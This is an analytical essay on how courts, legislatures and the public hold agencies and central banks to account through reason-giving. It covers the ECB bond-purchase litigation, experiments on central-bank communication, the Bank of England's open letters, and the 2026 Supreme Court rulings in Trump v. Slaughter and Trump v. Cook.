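Agencies seldom lose at the Supreme Court when accused of acting arbitrarily. In the roughly three decades after the car safety case, the justices decided 64 such claims, and the agency won 92 percent of them.

Appeals courts decide far more cases and are less forgiving, and their judges' votes vary with their politics. In *The Real World of Arbitrariness Review*, Miles and Sunstein (2008) examined judges' votes on decisions of the EPA and the National Labor Relations Board, which handles disputes between employers and unions. Judges appointed by Democratic presidents voted to uphold about 72 percent of the agencies' liberal decisions and 55 percent of their conservative ones. Republican appointees voted to uphold about 58 percent of the liberal decisions and 72 percent of the conservative ones.

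Judges appointed by presidents of different parties leaned in opposite directions when reviewing agencies' liberal and conservative decisions, which should not happen if hard-look review caught only bad explanations. Even if agencies explained one kind of decision better than the other, that would not explain the opposite leanings. Politics does not determine the result, however, since both groups of judges upheld most decisions of either kind. Sunstein and Miles (2009) add in *Depoliticizing Administrative Law* that the pattern is strongest when all the judges on a panel were appointed by presidents of the same party. A colleague appointed by the other party apparently restrains them.

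Miles and Sunstein suggest that courts should perhaps soften the test. Peter Strauss replied that political influence may appear in how judges apply the test without being caused by it. Judges disagreed along political lines long before 1983, and they would probably do so in other ways if the test were softer. Panels that mix appointees of both parties would address the problem more directly, without letting agencies explain less.

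An agency's chances in court also depend on how carefully it works. Earlier studies put agencies' usual success rate at around 70 percent. The Institute for Policy Integrity at New York University, which tracked lawsuits against the first Trump administration's policies, counted about 190 failures in nearly 250 cases. That count includes policies that agencies withdrew after being sued, so it overstates how often judges ruled against them. Davis Noll's *Tired of Winning*, an analysis of the administration's record, treats missing comment periods and inadequate explanations as two of the main grounds on which courts review rules; an agency can avoid both faults by taking more time.

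### More deference in 2025

In 2025 the Supreme Court told lower courts to demand less from agencies. In April it unanimously overturned a ruling that the Food and Drug Administration had unfairly changed its requirements before rejecting applications to sell flavoured e-cigarettes. In May it ruled 8 to 0 for a federal board that had approved an 88-mile railway to carry crude oil out of Utah. The board's environmental study ran to more than 3,600 pages, but an appeals court had found that the board had not sufficiently examined the drilling and refining that the line would encourage. Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote that judges should defer substantially to agencies on how far such a study needs to go.

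The railway case is hard to reconcile with the smog case, even though it concerned a single environmental statute and the three liberal justices reached the same result on narrower grounds. Kavanaugh joined the majority that blocked the EPA's plan for lack of an explanation, then less than a year later warned judges against nitpicking a 3,600-page study. An agency lawyer reading both decisions would struggle to say how much explanation courts require.

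### Interest rates and the courts

American courts have left interest-rate decisions almost entirely alone. In 1929 an appeals court rejected a lawsuit by an investor who complained that the Federal Reserve Bank of New York had raised its rate to discourage stock speculation. The judges thought court review of such decisions would be an "unthinkable burden" on any banking system.

Few people could bring such a case today, because a plaintiff normally has to show a particular injury and a rate rise affects nearly everyone indirectly. Mendes, in *Constitutive Powers and Justification*, agrees with three American legal scholars who see the rarity of lawsuits against the Fed as a sign of its almost unique power and autonomy. Lawsuits also take years, while the committee votes every few weeks, so a judge who annulled last year's rise would have no sensible remedy to order.

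As a result, nobody can make the Fed meet the standard that the car safety agency failed. A regulator that defended a billion-dollar rule with as little explanation as the Fed gave in its June 2026 statement would almost certainly lose in court.

### The German court and the European Central Bank

One court did demand better reasons from a central bank. In March 2015, with inflation close to zero, the ECB and the euro area's national central banks began to buy government bonds, eventually holding more than two trillion euros' worth. The purchases pushed down long-term interest rates. The EU treaties give the ECB control of monetary policy but leave economic policy mainly to national governments, and a group of Germans argued that buying on this scale went beyond monetary policy into economic policy. They took their case to the German Constitutional Court, which asked the EU's Court of Justice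 for a ruling.

In December 2018 the EU court found the purchases lawful. It held that economists' disagreement with the ECB's analysis did not prove a clear mistake, and that the central banks had to do no more than use their expertise carefully and accurately.

On May 5, 2020, the German court rejected this. It found that the ECB had pursued higher inflation without weighing the effects of its purchases on public debt, savings, pensions, house prices and failing companies that cheap credit kept alive. If the ECB had weighed them, it had not recorded doing so. The court also faulted the German government and parliament for not challenging the ECB.

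The court had no authority over the ECB, but it did over the Bundesbank, the largest of the national central banks taking part. It ordered the Bundesbank to stop buying after three months unless the ECB's governing council adopted a new decision showing "in a comprehensible and substantiated manner" that the economic effects were not disproportionate to the monetary goal. The order was bold; the court had never reviewed a Bundesbank decision in the decades when the bank set German interest rates.

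Critics were alarmed, partly because the pandemic had just begun and the ECB was buying bonds to contain the damage. They also feared that governments in Hungary and Poland would follow Germany's example and ignore EU rulings they disliked.

The dispute then faded. The ECB insisted that it answered only to the EU court, but its council discussed the benefits and side effects of its bond purchases at its June 3–4 meeting and published an account three weeks later. The ECB also allowed the Bundesbank to give documents, some confidential, to the German government and parliament. The parliament declared itself satisfied in July, and in August the Bundesbank's president, Jens Weidmann, said the ECB had met the German court's demands. The purchases continued throughout, and in 2021 the German court rejected applications to enforce its judgment more strictly.

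### Accountability or paperwork

Mendes thinks that neither court had a workable way to control the ECB. Under the treaty, the ECB must maintain price stability, but what this requires becomes clear only through the ECB's own decisions. She calls such powers "constitutive". Judges therefore have no fixed standard for deciding whether the ECB has exceeded its mandate. The German court's proportionality test needed definite interests to weigh against each other, as when a judge weighs a newspaper's freedom against a politician's privacy. A central bank's decision affects savers, borrowers, taxpayers and the unemployed all at once, and the bank has many alternatives. The EU court avoided this difficulty by deferring so completely that, in her view, it let the ECB decide the limits of its own powers.

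She considers the episode a failure of judicial control over substance. The ECB could satisfy the German court by gathering information that was already partly public, and its policy did not change. But she also thinks critics overlooked that the court was right to return the question to elected politicians and to insist on reasons.

Mendes's proposal relies less on judges. In court, the duty to give reasons is a "norm of control", and judges check only that they can follow the reasoning. Mendes argues that it is also a "norm of conduct", which binds officials as they decide, even if nobody can sue. The ECB would have to tell the European Parliament and the member states which interests its policy helps, which it harms and why it chose that balance. Parliaments could then contest the choice, although the ECB would not have to obey them. She does not claim that this would make monetary policy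 democratic.

There is good evidence that the German ruling produced only paperwork. The ECB supplied its reasons five years after it started buying bonds, so an American court would have ignored them under the *Chenery* rule. The German parliament accepted the documents within weeks, and the public could not read all of them.

Yet the ruling also had some of the elements of accountability in Bovens's sense. The court asked a question, the ECB answered it despite denying that it owed the court an answer, and the threat to withdraw the Bundesbank was a real sanction. The most important evidence is the monetary policy strategy that the ECB published a year later, in July 2021, in which it said that it would evaluate the proportionality and possible side effects of its measures as part of deciding on them. The weighing would then take place before the decision, as Mendes wants, rather than after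 a lawsuit.

On balance, the German court made the ECB explain its policy better but did not correct it. The ECB's 2021 promise would count for more if its published accounts showed that the council had reduced or abandoned a bond programme because of the programme's effects on savers or house prices.

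## Who reads and understands the reasons

The German court wanted the ECB to explain its bond purchases comprehensibly. Lawyers and ministers could follow the explanation well enough, but most other Germans would have struggled. In research published two years before the ruling, only 6 percent of German respondents correctly answered three simple multiple-choice questions about the ECB, including one about its main objective. Blinder, Ehrmann and colleagues (2022) report that figure in *Central Bank Communication with the General Public*, a review whose findings from other countries are about as discouraging.

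### What the public knows

In a 2009 survey, Dutch households judged eleven statements about the ECB's main objective true or false. On average they got fewer than five right, when guessing would average five and a half. Most company managers in New Zealand, the first country to adopt an inflation target, did not know who ran the central bank or what it was trying to achieve. American households tend to think that a rise in the Fed's interest rate increases inflation, perhaps because they see both as bad news and so associate them.

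Few Americans know the Fed's inflation target either. In May 2018, Coibion, Gorodnichenko and Weber asked households what inflation rate the Fed was trying to achieve in the long run (*Monetary Policy Communications and Their Effects on Household Inflation Expectations*, 2022). Fewer than 20 percent correctly said 2 percent, and almost 40 percent said 10 percent or more. Many answers were probably guesses, since households could not choose "don't know", but people who have to guess the target have not been following the Fed's reasons.

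Ignoring a central bank can be sensible when prices are stable, because learning about it takes time and brings little benefit. Between the early 2000s and 2019, the share of British households with "no idea" what inflation would be in a year's time rose from about 10 percent to nearly 20 percent. Google searches for "inflation" in the United States, Canada and Germany jumped when prices began to climb in 2021. Public ignorance is therefore partly a result of central banks' success in keeping prices stable, but it also means that people start paying attention only after something has gone wrong.

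The documents themselves are hard to read. A common measure, the Flesch-Kincaid grade level, estimates how many years of schooling a text requires:

grade level = 0.39 × words per sentence + 11.8 × syllables per word − 15.59

On the Flesch-Kincaid grade-level formula, a text with 25 words per sentence and 1.8 syllables per word scores 15.4, which is university level, while one with 12 words per sentence and 1.4 syllables per word scores 5.6. According to McMahon (2018), one of the economists who studied the Fed's transcripts, the Bank of England's main publications require 14 to 18 years of schooling and political speeches about eight. The formula measures only the lengths of sentences and words, so a short statement that gives no reasons can be rated very easy to read.

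### One number or the whole statement

Coibion and his co-authors also tested what happens when the Fed's reasons do reach people. In 2018 they randomly divided nearly 20,000 Americans into nine groups. One group read the Fed's entire statement from a recent meeting, and another read a *USA Today* article about the same meeting. Other groups received a single fact, such as the 2 percent target, and a control group received nothing. Everyone forecast inflation for the next twelve months before and after this step, and many did so again three and six months later.

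The table shows how far each group's average forecast moved compared with the control group's, in percentage points.

| Information | Immediately | After three months | After six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Fed's 2% target | −1.0 | −0.3 | No clear effect |
| The Fed's forecast of 1.9% inflation | −1.1 | −0.2 | No clear effect |
| The Fed's full statement | −1.2 | No clear effect | No clear effect |
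| *USA Today* article | −0.4 | No clear effect | No clear effect |
| US population grew 2% in three years | −0.2 | No clear effect | No clear effect |

The last row is a placebo. Population growth has little to do with next year's prices, so the small drop suggests that seeing "2 percent" anywhere pulls people's answers towards it. This may account for about a fifth of the target's immediate effect.

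In the experiment, reading the Fed's full statement, which described the economy and the committee's aims, changed people's forecasts about as much as reading one sentence giving the target. That is convenient for a central bank that wants to influence expectations, but disappointing for anyone who hopes citizens will weigh the bank's reasons. But the experiment measured forecasts, and a reader could have fully understood the Fed's argument without changing her forecast.

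The weak effect of the newspaper article matters because people mostly hear about central banks through the media. In a 2021 survey, households in the euro area named television and the printed press as their main sources on the ECB, and few used its website. Coibion and colleagues think that readers discounted the article because they distrust newspapers, and their respondents did rate newspapers as less credible than friends or even social media. But the articles also differed in content from the Fed's statement. One described inflation as "creeping higher", which gave readers little reason to lower their forecasts. The researchers could not separate the two explanations by presenting the Fed's statement as a newspaper article, because they had committed to telling participants the truth.

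Even the strongest of these effects probably overstates what a central bank can achieve, because everyone in an experiment receives the message. When the Fed announced a new strategy in August 2020, only a few of the American consumers surveyed that day had heard any news about monetary policy. After the ECB changed its inflation target in 2021, most households in a euro-area survey heard nothing about the bank for two months.

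### Plainer summaries

In November 2017 the Bank of England added a plain-English summary, with icons and charts, to its quarterly Inflation Report to make its reasons easier to follow. Haldane and McMahon (2018), in *Central Bank Communications and the General Public*, tested it on 285 members of the public and a group of new graduate students in economics at Oxford, showing each person either this summary or the traditional one. Both groups found the plain version easier to understand. It moved the public's view of the economy closer to the Bank's but did not improve their opinion of the Bank. The students thought better of the Bank after reading it, though their view of the economy changed little.

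People often overestimate how much they have understood, so Bholat, Broughton and colleagues (2018), in *Enhancing central bank communications with behavioural insights*, repeated the test with 2,275 people and added five factual questions. They also wrote a third version, which said "rising prices" instead of "inflation" and explained the Bank's decision through prices, pay and jobs, and a fourth, which shortened the plain one. Readers of the traditional summary answered 2.02 questions correctly on average. The plain version raised the score by 25 percent, and the version about daily life raised it by 42 percent, to 2.85. The share of people who got at least four answers right rose from one in eight to one in three. The plain version also raised readers' ratings of their own understanding by half a point out of five, as in the earlier experiment.

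Some of the results overstate how much the simpler texts helped. When asked how much a friend who spends £100 a week on groceries should budget for next year, 58 percent of participants who read the version about daily life answered correctly, compared with 27 percent of those who read the traditional summary. But the version about daily life had explained what 2 percent inflation does to the price of a £100 basket of goods, which nearly gave away the answer. On the other hand, more people abandoned the experiment when they got the traditional summary. If those who left were the most confused, the true gap in understanding was larger.

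Plain writing clearly helps readers understand, and it takes little effort. It did much less for trust, which rose slightly among readers of the version about daily life and not measurably among readers of the other versions. Simplifying can also mislead: Australian borrowers remembered the date in their central bank's guidance but forgot the condition attached to it.

All five questions tested only whether people had understood what the Bank said. Someone who answered all five correctly would know that the interest rate was 0.5 percent and that prices were rising faster than the target, but could still not tell whether 0.5 percent was the right rate.

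### Readers who act for everyone else

Published reasons can put pressure on an agency even if few people read them. Hardly anyone reads aircraft safety reports before flying, but airlines have reason to worry about them because the few who do will object to problems they find. Intermediaries, such as journalists, courts, legislative committees and rival experts, can read an agency's technical reasons on the public's behalf. In 1984 the political scientists Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz compared oversight that relies on outsiders' complaints to a fire alarm. The organic growers who objected to the FDA's nine-month wait for manure provided this kind of oversight, and consumers who had never heard of the rule may have benefited.

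Published reasons hold a central bank or agency accountable only if their readers are competent enough to recognise a bad reason and independent enough of the institution to say so. The readers also need differing interests, because people look hardest for mistakes that hurt them. Somebody with power also has to listen to their objections.

It is hard to find readers who are both competent to judge a central bank's reasons and independent of the bank. Heldt and Herzog (2021), in *The Limits of Transparency*, argue that the economists best able to judge the ECB often trained with its staff, depend on it for data or hope to work there. According to a count they cite, an average of 39 percent of articles in macroeconomics journals between 2006 and 2015 had at least one author from a central bank. Most articles had no such author, and economists who work with a central bank can still criticise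 it. But a young researcher has more to gain from a friendly relationship with the ECB than from a reputation for attacking it.

Bond traders don't depend on a central bank's goodwill in this way, and they read its statements more closely than anyone. But they read them to predict the next decision, and a trader who sees the bank making a mistake can profit from it without warning the public.

Journalists want to inform the public, and research on newspaper coverage of the ECB found that they assess it critically. But they also depend on the bank for material. One study found that the Bank of England's drafting influenced media coverage of the bank more than the state of the economy did. Interest groups have a stronger motive to check the details, but the record of comments on American rules shows that those with money do so far more often.

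Heldt and Herzog call for more "competent antagonism", their term for criticism from people who understand the subject and can describe an alternative. They propose an independent board to question the ECB. Its members would mostly be experts nominated for limited terms by civil society organisations, such as consumer groups. Its powers could range from giving advice to vetoing some policies. The advisory version seems sensible, because it would pay people with different loyalties to read the bank's reasons. A board with a veto would be another unelected body making monetary policy, and someone would have to hold it to account.

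### What legislators ask

Legislative committees can summon a central banker and demand an answer, which most other readers cannot do, but they usually lack expertise. According to PSA Parliaments (2018), committees of the British House of Commons lack the staff to assess competing claims, except by judging whether they sound plausible. One of their clearest successes with the Bank of England required no economics. In 2017 a deputy governor, Charlotte Hogg, resigned after the Treasury Committee criticised her for incomplete answers. She had not disclosed that her brother worked for Barclays, which the Bank regulates.

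In *The accountability gap*, Schonhardt-Bailey, Dann and Chapman (2022) compared hearings on monetary policy in Britain and the United States from 2006 to 2009. They used software to measure whether politicians and central bankers were discussing the same themes, then read selected exchanges and coded them for partisanship and for the quality of the questions and answers. British MPs discussed monetary policy with the governor and hardly ever made partisan points, while members of Congress often turned away from the details to address their constituents. Earlier research on legislatures had suggested the opposite, that the American system would do better because party discipline is weaker there.

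The difference is probably due partly to the committees' jobs. British select committees mainly oversee the government and public bodies, whereas congressional committees also write laws and give their members publicity that helps them seek re-election. A congresswoman who tells the Fed's chair about closed factories in her district may still be doing something useful, since he might not otherwise have to answer for them in public. A high score from the software also doesn't necessarily mean that the questioning was searching, because an MP who had simply adopted the governor's vocabulary would score well too.

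Akbik (2025), in *Is the grass really greener on the other side?*, classified the purpose of 1,014 questions that members of Congress asked the Fed and members of the European Parliament asked the ECB between March 2020 and March 2022. Members of Congress asked many more questions and followed up more often, but mostly wanted information. Members of the European Parliament more often asked the ECB to justify a decision or change its priorities, for instance on climate change, and the ECB spent much of its time defending itself. Akbik concludes that the ECB faced the higher standard of accountability.

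This is surprising, because Congress can rewrite the Fed's mandate with an ordinary law, while the European Parliament can do almost nothing to the ECB. Heldt and Herzog had reasoned that members of the European Parliament would have no incentive to examine the bank closely because they have so little power over it. Akbik's count suggests that legislators will ask for reasons even when they cannot punish a bad answer, and that power over a central bank does not make them good at questioning it.

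### The charge of blind deference

Even when the alarm works well, most citizens still rely on other people's judgement. The philosopher Cristina Lafont argues in *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020) that this can be incompatible with governing themselves. She accepts that people have to rely on others in politics, as they do elsewhere, but she rejects blind deference, in which citizens must obey decisions with no way to make sure that those decisions answer to their own interests and convictions. A homeowner seems to be in that position if her mortgage payments go up because a committee has raised interest rates and she cannot tell a good reason for the rise from a bad one. If she relied instead on the economists who check the committee, she would only be deferring to different people.

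The usual reply is that people can be justified in trusting experts without mastering the subject. A patient who cannot read a scan can still notice that two radiologists disagree, or that one of them owns the clinic that would do the operation. *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), by the philosopher Alvin Goldman, lists five signs outsiders can use: how well experts answer their opponents, whether other experts agree, and the experts' qualifications, interests and track records. Goldman warned that agreement means little if the other experts are only repeating the first one. The close ties between central banks and academic economists therefore make agreement between them weaker evidence.

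Published reasons give some useful signs to people who cannot judge the reasons themselves. A reader who skips all nine explanations in the Bank of England's minutes can still see that the committee split 5 to 4 and treat the decision as close. The ECB does not publish its members' votes, so its readers lack this sign.

People may not base their trust on such signs. Most people in the euro area trust the ECB, although many are unsure of its main objective, according to SUERF's *What happens when central banks communicate with non experts*. Trust in the bank fell after the financial crisis, which might reflect its record. But trust also tends to be lower in regions where people distrust one another, which has nothing to do with the ECB's competence. Better scrutiny will not necessarily raise trust either. Schonhardt-Bailey (2022), in *Deliberative accountability in parliamentary committees*,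 notes that trust in governments and politicians has fallen while demands on them to account for themselves have grown. A fall in trust need not be a failure, since scrutiny can show that an institution deserves less of it.

The reply also works better for facts than for values. An expert's record can show that she forecasts inflation well, but not how many jobs a country should give up to reduce it. Van 't Klooster argues that central bankers routinely make such value judgments. A citizen has no reason to defer to an economist on these, and doesn't need to understand bond markets to have a view.

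### The inflation of 2021 to 2023

Inflation after the pandemic tested both the fire alarm and the case for justified trust. Some of those who raised concerns were competent readers outside the central banks who were hard to ignore. In February 2021 Larry Summers, a former US treasury secretary, warned in *The Washington Post* that government spending might cause inflation of a kind Americans had not seen in a generation. In July a House of Lords committee, whose members included a former governor of the Bank of England, asked the Bank to explain why it expected higher inflation to be short-lived.

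The Fed gave its reasons too. At Jackson Hole in August 2021, its chair, Jerome Powell, gave five reasons to think the inflation would pass, including that the largest price rises were confined to a few goods and that wages were not growing too fast. Anyone could check these claims against the monthly figures, and over the following months several of them did not hold up. In November, Powell told a Senate committee that it was time to retire the word "transitory". The Fed raised its rate in March 2022, and inflation peaked at 9.1 percent that June.

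The warning therefore came more than a year before the Fed acted. Because Powell had stated his reasons, outsiders could see which of them were wrong. But he probably changed his mind because of the data, and no overseer forced him to respond sooner. During these same months, which Akbik's count covers, members of Congress were mostly asking the Fed for information.

In the spring of 2021, a citizen would have had good grounds to trust the Fed. It had kept inflation low for three decades, most forecasters agreed with it, and economists such as Paul Krugman rejected Larry Summers's warning about inflation. Her trust would have been justified but mistaken, as a sound record is of little help when economic conditions are new. Even the warnings were only partly right. In 2023 Ben Bernanke and Olivier Blanchard attributed most of the early surge to energy, food and shortages rather than to an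 overheated labour market.

Trust in the Bank of England did fall afterwards. In the Bank's own survey, more people were dissatisfied than satisfied with it in 2022, and by August 2023 the balance was the worst since the survey began in 1999. People withdrew their approval when the results were bad, so they were not deferring blindly. But their judgement was crude, because they were also reacting to a war that had raised the price of gas, and they made it only after their wages had lost value.

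Lafont's objection applies most strongly to the Fed's 2020 decision to stop raising rates preemptively, before inflation appeared. The Fed accepted a greater risk of rising prices in exchange for more jobs, a tradeoff that most voters could have understood and debated. It published and explained the strategy, but the survey taken on the day of the announcement suggests that hardly anyone heard about it.

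## Powers to overrule, dismiss and rewrite the mandate

Few voters noticed the Fed's new strategy in 2020, but Congress could have forbidden it with an ordinary law, and Fed officials knew that. Somebody can likewise overrule most bodies that publish reasons, cut their budgets, replace their leaders or rewrite their mandates. If such a body prepares carefully and corrects its mistakes, its officials may be responding to those powers, and publishing reasons may have contributed little.

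The effect of publishing reasons can be confounded with the effect of a minister's power to dismiss. Suppose one agency must publish reasons and corrects a fifth of its bad rules, while a more secretive agency corrects none. If a minister can dismiss the head of the open agency but not the head of the secretive one, nobody can tell from these figures whether the reasons or the minister's power made the difference.

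Overseers can also influence decisions without using their powers. A central banker who expects the government to overrule a large rate rise may choose a small one, leaving the government nothing to overrule. Counting how often overseers act will therefore understate their influence.

The Fed's transcripts come closest to separating the two explanations. In 1993 the Fed began to disclose more, while the president and Congress kept the same legal powers over it, and newer committee members started to arrive better prepared. One complication is that Representative Gonzalez, who pressed for the transcripts, also had a bill that would have let the president choose the heads of the regional reserve banks. But longer-serving members faced that threat too, so it does not easily explain why newer ones changed more.

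### Four bodies compared

The table shows how things stood in late 2026 for three central banks and a typical American regulatory agency.

| | What it must explain | Who can reverse its decisions | Who can dismiss its heads | How to change its mandate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal Reserve | Votes and reasons in a yearly report; testimony to Congress twice a year | Congress, by passing a law | The president, for a substantial cause and after hearing the governor's reply | An ordinary law |
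| European Central Bank | A yearly report and hearings in the European Parliament; the grounds of its legal acts | The EU's Court of Justice, if a decision is unlawful | The Court of Justice, for serious misconduct or unfitness, at the ECB's own request | A treaty change that every member state ratifies |
| Reserve Bank of Australia | Its decisions, under an agreement with the treasurer; parliamentary hearings | The government, through a formal override | The government, on narrow grounds such as incapacity or bankruptcy | An ordinary law; the treasurer and the bank agree on the inflation target |
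| US regulatory agency | The grounds of each rule and its answers to significant comments; usually an impact analysis for costly rules | Courts; Congress, by passing a law; White House reviewers, before a rule is final | The president, at will | An ordinary law |

The Fed publishes far more than the law requires. The committee chooses to issue statements, hold press conferences and publish minutes, so Warsh could shorten the statement without asking Congress.

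Politicians have the least power over the ECB. A single national parliament can block a change to its mandate, and no politician can overrule the bank. Yet Akbik found that members of the European Parliament press it to justify itself.

Australia's government can overrule the central bank on monetary policy, but it must defend the decision in public. If the treasurer and the bank cannot settle a disagreement, the bank's board first gives the treasurer a written statement of its views. The government can then set the policy by formal order and must accept responsibility for it. Within 15 sitting days, the treasurer must give both houses of parliament the order, the government's reasons and the bank's statement.

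No Australian government has used this power. The outside experts who reviewed the bank in 2023 wanted to abolish the power. In 2024 the Greens asked the treasurer, Jim Chalmers, to use it to force a rate cut. He refused, but parliament kept the power when it reformed the bank later that year. The power may have gone unused because the bank avoids decisions a government would overturn, or because treasurers would rather let the bank take the blame for high rates. The second explanation seems more likely for 2022 and 2023, when the bank raised its rate thirteen times and made itself very unpopular.

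### Letters to the chancellor

The Bank of England has a long record of explaining missed inflation targets and facing hardly any penalty. Its governor must write an open letter to the chancellor of the exchequer, the finance minister, whenever inflation is more than one percentage point above or below the 2 percent target, and must write again if it is still that far off after three months. According to HM Treasury's *HMT open letters*, the governor should explain why inflation missed the target, what the Bank is doing about it, how long inflation should take to return to target, and what trade-off the Bank has made between steady inflation and steady output.

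In 1998 the economist Charlie Bean, who later joined the Bank, estimated that inflation would miss the target by enough to require a letter perhaps 40 to 60 percent of the time. The first letter came only after ten years (Financial News, *Bank of England tells MPs annual remit setting is atypical*, 2026). Mervyn King wrote it in April 2007, when inflation reached 3.1 percent, and he had written 14 by February 2012. By late 2026 the total was about forty, including several explaining why inflation was too low.

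The letter that Andrew Bailey sent on April 30, 2026 is typical. Inflation had risen to 3.3 percent in March, although the Bank had expected it to fall to about 2 percent from April. Bailey (2026) blamed mainly the war in the Middle East, which had restricted shipping through the Strait of Hormuz. Petrol had risen from 130 pence a litre in February to about 157 in April. Services prices were also rising by 4.5 percent a year, too fast for the target. The Bank's staff now expected inflation of 3.3 percent in the third quarter, 1.4 points more than they had forecast in February. The committee had kept its interest rate at 3.75 percent.

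In the letter, Bailey was specific about the causes of inflation but vague about the committee's choices. He promised to bring inflation back to 2 percent "in the medium term" and listed what the committee considers when deciding how long that is, but he gave no date. He also didn't say how much output or employment the committee was protecting by not raising the rate, so a chancellor who wanted to dispute that trade-off would have had few specifics to challenge.

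Rachel Reeves, then chancellor, replied the same day. Her letter, HM Treasury's *CPI inflation* (2026), acknowledged the Bank's new projection, and her reply the previous December, HM Treasury's *CPI inflation* (2025), welcomed the Bank's assessment that inflation had passed its peak. The letters published in March 2024 (HM Treasury, 2024) and June 2025 (HM Treasury, 2025) also have matching dates. The Treasury presumably sees the governor's letter in advance, so a same-day reply doesn't prove that nobody examined it. But when both sides publish at once, the public doesn't see any questioning.

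The correspondence has had few visible consequences. King wrote nine of his letters between February 2010 and February 2012, as inflation climbed to 5.2 percent. Throughout that period the Bank kept its rate at 0.5 percent, and in October 2011 it resumed buying bonds to stimulate the economy. King blamed a higher sales tax and higher energy and import prices, and said they would not push up inflation for long. Two chancellors accepted this explanation. Inflation was back at 2 percent by the end of 2013, so the Bank's policy probably hadn't needed correcting.

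In September 2021, Bank of England governor Andrew Bailey had to write to the chancellor to explain inflation of 3.2 percent. The Bank kept its rate at 0.1 percent until December, and inflation passed 11 percent the following year. The governor and chancellor exchanged letters every three months until March 2024, but no chancellor used the Treasury's legal power to give the Bank orders in extreme circumstances.

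The government has also left the target alone, although it resets the Bank's remit every year. In March, a Treasury minister told Parliament in a written answer that there were no plans to change the target (Livermore, *Bank of England*, 2026). The Governor and the Chancellor exchanged letters again in September (Bank of England, *Exchange of letters between the Governor and the Chancellor regarding CPI Inflation*, 2026), and a new chancellor confirmed the 2 percent target on October 28 (Financial News, *Healey confirms 2% inflation target for MPC*, 2026). The committee raised its rate to 4 percent in November (Bank of England, *Bank rate increased to 4%*, 2026). Persistent inflation explains that rise better than the duty to write letters about it does.

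The procedure still has a clear advantage over most reason-giving because the Bank cannot choose when to explain itself. Bailey also copied his April letter to the chair of Parliament's Treasury Committee, who can call him in and ask for the missing date. The letters would be more useful if the chancellor had to reply a few weeks later, saying whether the government accepted the trade-off.

### Rebecca Slaughter and Lisa Cook

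In March 2025 President Trump dismissed Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, the last two Democrats on the Federal Trade Commission. The law let him remove commissioners only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. He cited none of these grounds and told them their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. Slaughter challenged her dismissal in court.

Slaughter lost *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026) in the U.S. Supreme Court on June 29, 2026. The justices voted 6 to 3 to overrule a 1935 decision that had allowed Congress to protect commissioners from dismissal without cause, as the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) explains. Chief Justice Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives all executive power to the president, and that the Federal Trade Commission uses this power when it writes binding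 rules, investigates companies and takes them to court. Its members must therefore answer to the president, and Congress cannot limit his right to dismiss them.

Roberts also argued on democratic grounds that when one elected person is in charge, people know "whom to blame—and whom to fire". He doubted that independence produces neutral expertise, because he thought commissioners protected from the president tend to become more obedient to Congress.

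The ruling left the agencies' other duties in place. Roberts noted that in earlier cases of this kind, the Court had struck down the protection against dismissal and kept the rest of the statute. A commission that wants to regulate an industry must still publish its proposal, answer significant comments and defend its reasons in court.

Justice Neil Gorsuch agreed with the result but worried that it gave the president control of agencies that make rules and judge disputes. Congress had given them those powers over the decades, perhaps because it thought presidents would not control them. Gorsuch said of the agencies' power to judge disputes in-house that "now the house is white". He imagined a company, disliked by the White House, that survives an investigation by the communications regulator only to find that the trade commission has banned one of its business practices.

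Gorsuch pointed out that Congress will find it hard to take these powers back. It granted them by simple majorities, but a president who wants to keep them can veto a repeal, and overriding a veto takes two thirds of both houses. So although an ordinary law can change an agency's mandate, passing one is harder in practice than it sounds.

Justice Sonia Sotomayor argued in dissent that some decisions should depend on judgement and expertise, not only on who is in office. The ABA Journal reported that Columbia law professor Gillian Metzger found parts of the majority opinion so broad that they could give Trump direct control over nearly all federal employees.

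On the same day, the Court treated the Fed differently. In August 2025 a federal housing official had accused Lisa Cook, a Fed governor, of claiming two homes at once as her main residence to get cheaper mortgages. Within half an hour of the accusation appearing online, Trump posted that she "must resign, now!!!" Five days later he wrote to dismiss her. No president had tried to dismiss a governor before in the Fed's 111 years.

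In *Trump v. Cook* (2026), the U.S. Supreme Court kept Cook in office by 5 votes to 4 while her lawsuit continues. Roberts wrote this opinion too, and only he and Justice Kavanaugh were in both majorities. The law lets a president remove a governor "for cause", and the Court held that this requires a serious reason. It also held that Trump had to explain the evidence to Cook, give her a way to respond and set a deadline for her response, and that a social media post did not meet these requirements.

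The president therefore must give a Fed governor reasons before dismissing her, but need not do so for a trade commissioner. Roberts was concerned about pretext. If any mistake were enough for dismissal, a president could always find one, and every governor would know that when voting on interest rates. The EU's Court of Justice gave similar protection in 2019, when it annulled Latvia's suspension of its central bank governor because Latvia had not produced enough evidence against him.

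The protection is limited, because the justices did not decide whether Cook had done anything wrong and left Trump free to try again with a proper procedure. Democracy Docket's *Shattering decades of precedent, Supreme Court expands Trump’s dismissal powers* reports that he promised "appropriate action immediately".

Roberts justified the Fed's special treatment mainly on the historical ground that Congress had kept the First and Second Banks of the United States, founded in 1791 and 1816, largely free of presidential control. Justice Clarence Thomas replied that those banks did not regulate anyone. He has a point, because a Fed governor voting on rules for commercial banks does much the same work as a commissioner voting on rules for advertisers. The majority seems to have recognized this problem, since it would not promise that Congress could give the Fed further regulatory powers remote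 from monetary policy.

### What the contrast can reveal

American commissions must still explain their decisions to the public, though they have lost their insulation from the president. The Fed has kept its insulation and now explains less, but the dates don't support the idea that feeling safe led its officials to stop explaining themselves. Warsh's first shortened statement came on June 17, twelve days before the rulings, and the Fed's governors had the same legal protection during the decades when the Fed was becoming more open.

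The contrast shows that the duty to give reasons is separate from protection against dismissal. A court can remove the protection without changing the duty, so a commissioner who carefully explains decisions to the public can still be dismissed.

Over the next few years the commissions could provide a better test. Presidents could always dismiss the head of the Environmental Protection Agency, so the ruling made no direct difference there. Researchers could compare agencies like it with the commissions:

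effect of losing protection = change at the commissions − change at agencies that never had protection

Suppose, with invented numbers, that courts rejected the reasons for 30 percent of challenged rules at both kinds of agency before the ruling, and that the figure then rose to 40 percent at the commissions and 35 percent at the others. The estimated effect of the ruling is the difference between the two increases, 10 − 5, or five percentage points. Researchers could make the same comparison using the share of rules that agencies change after public comments.

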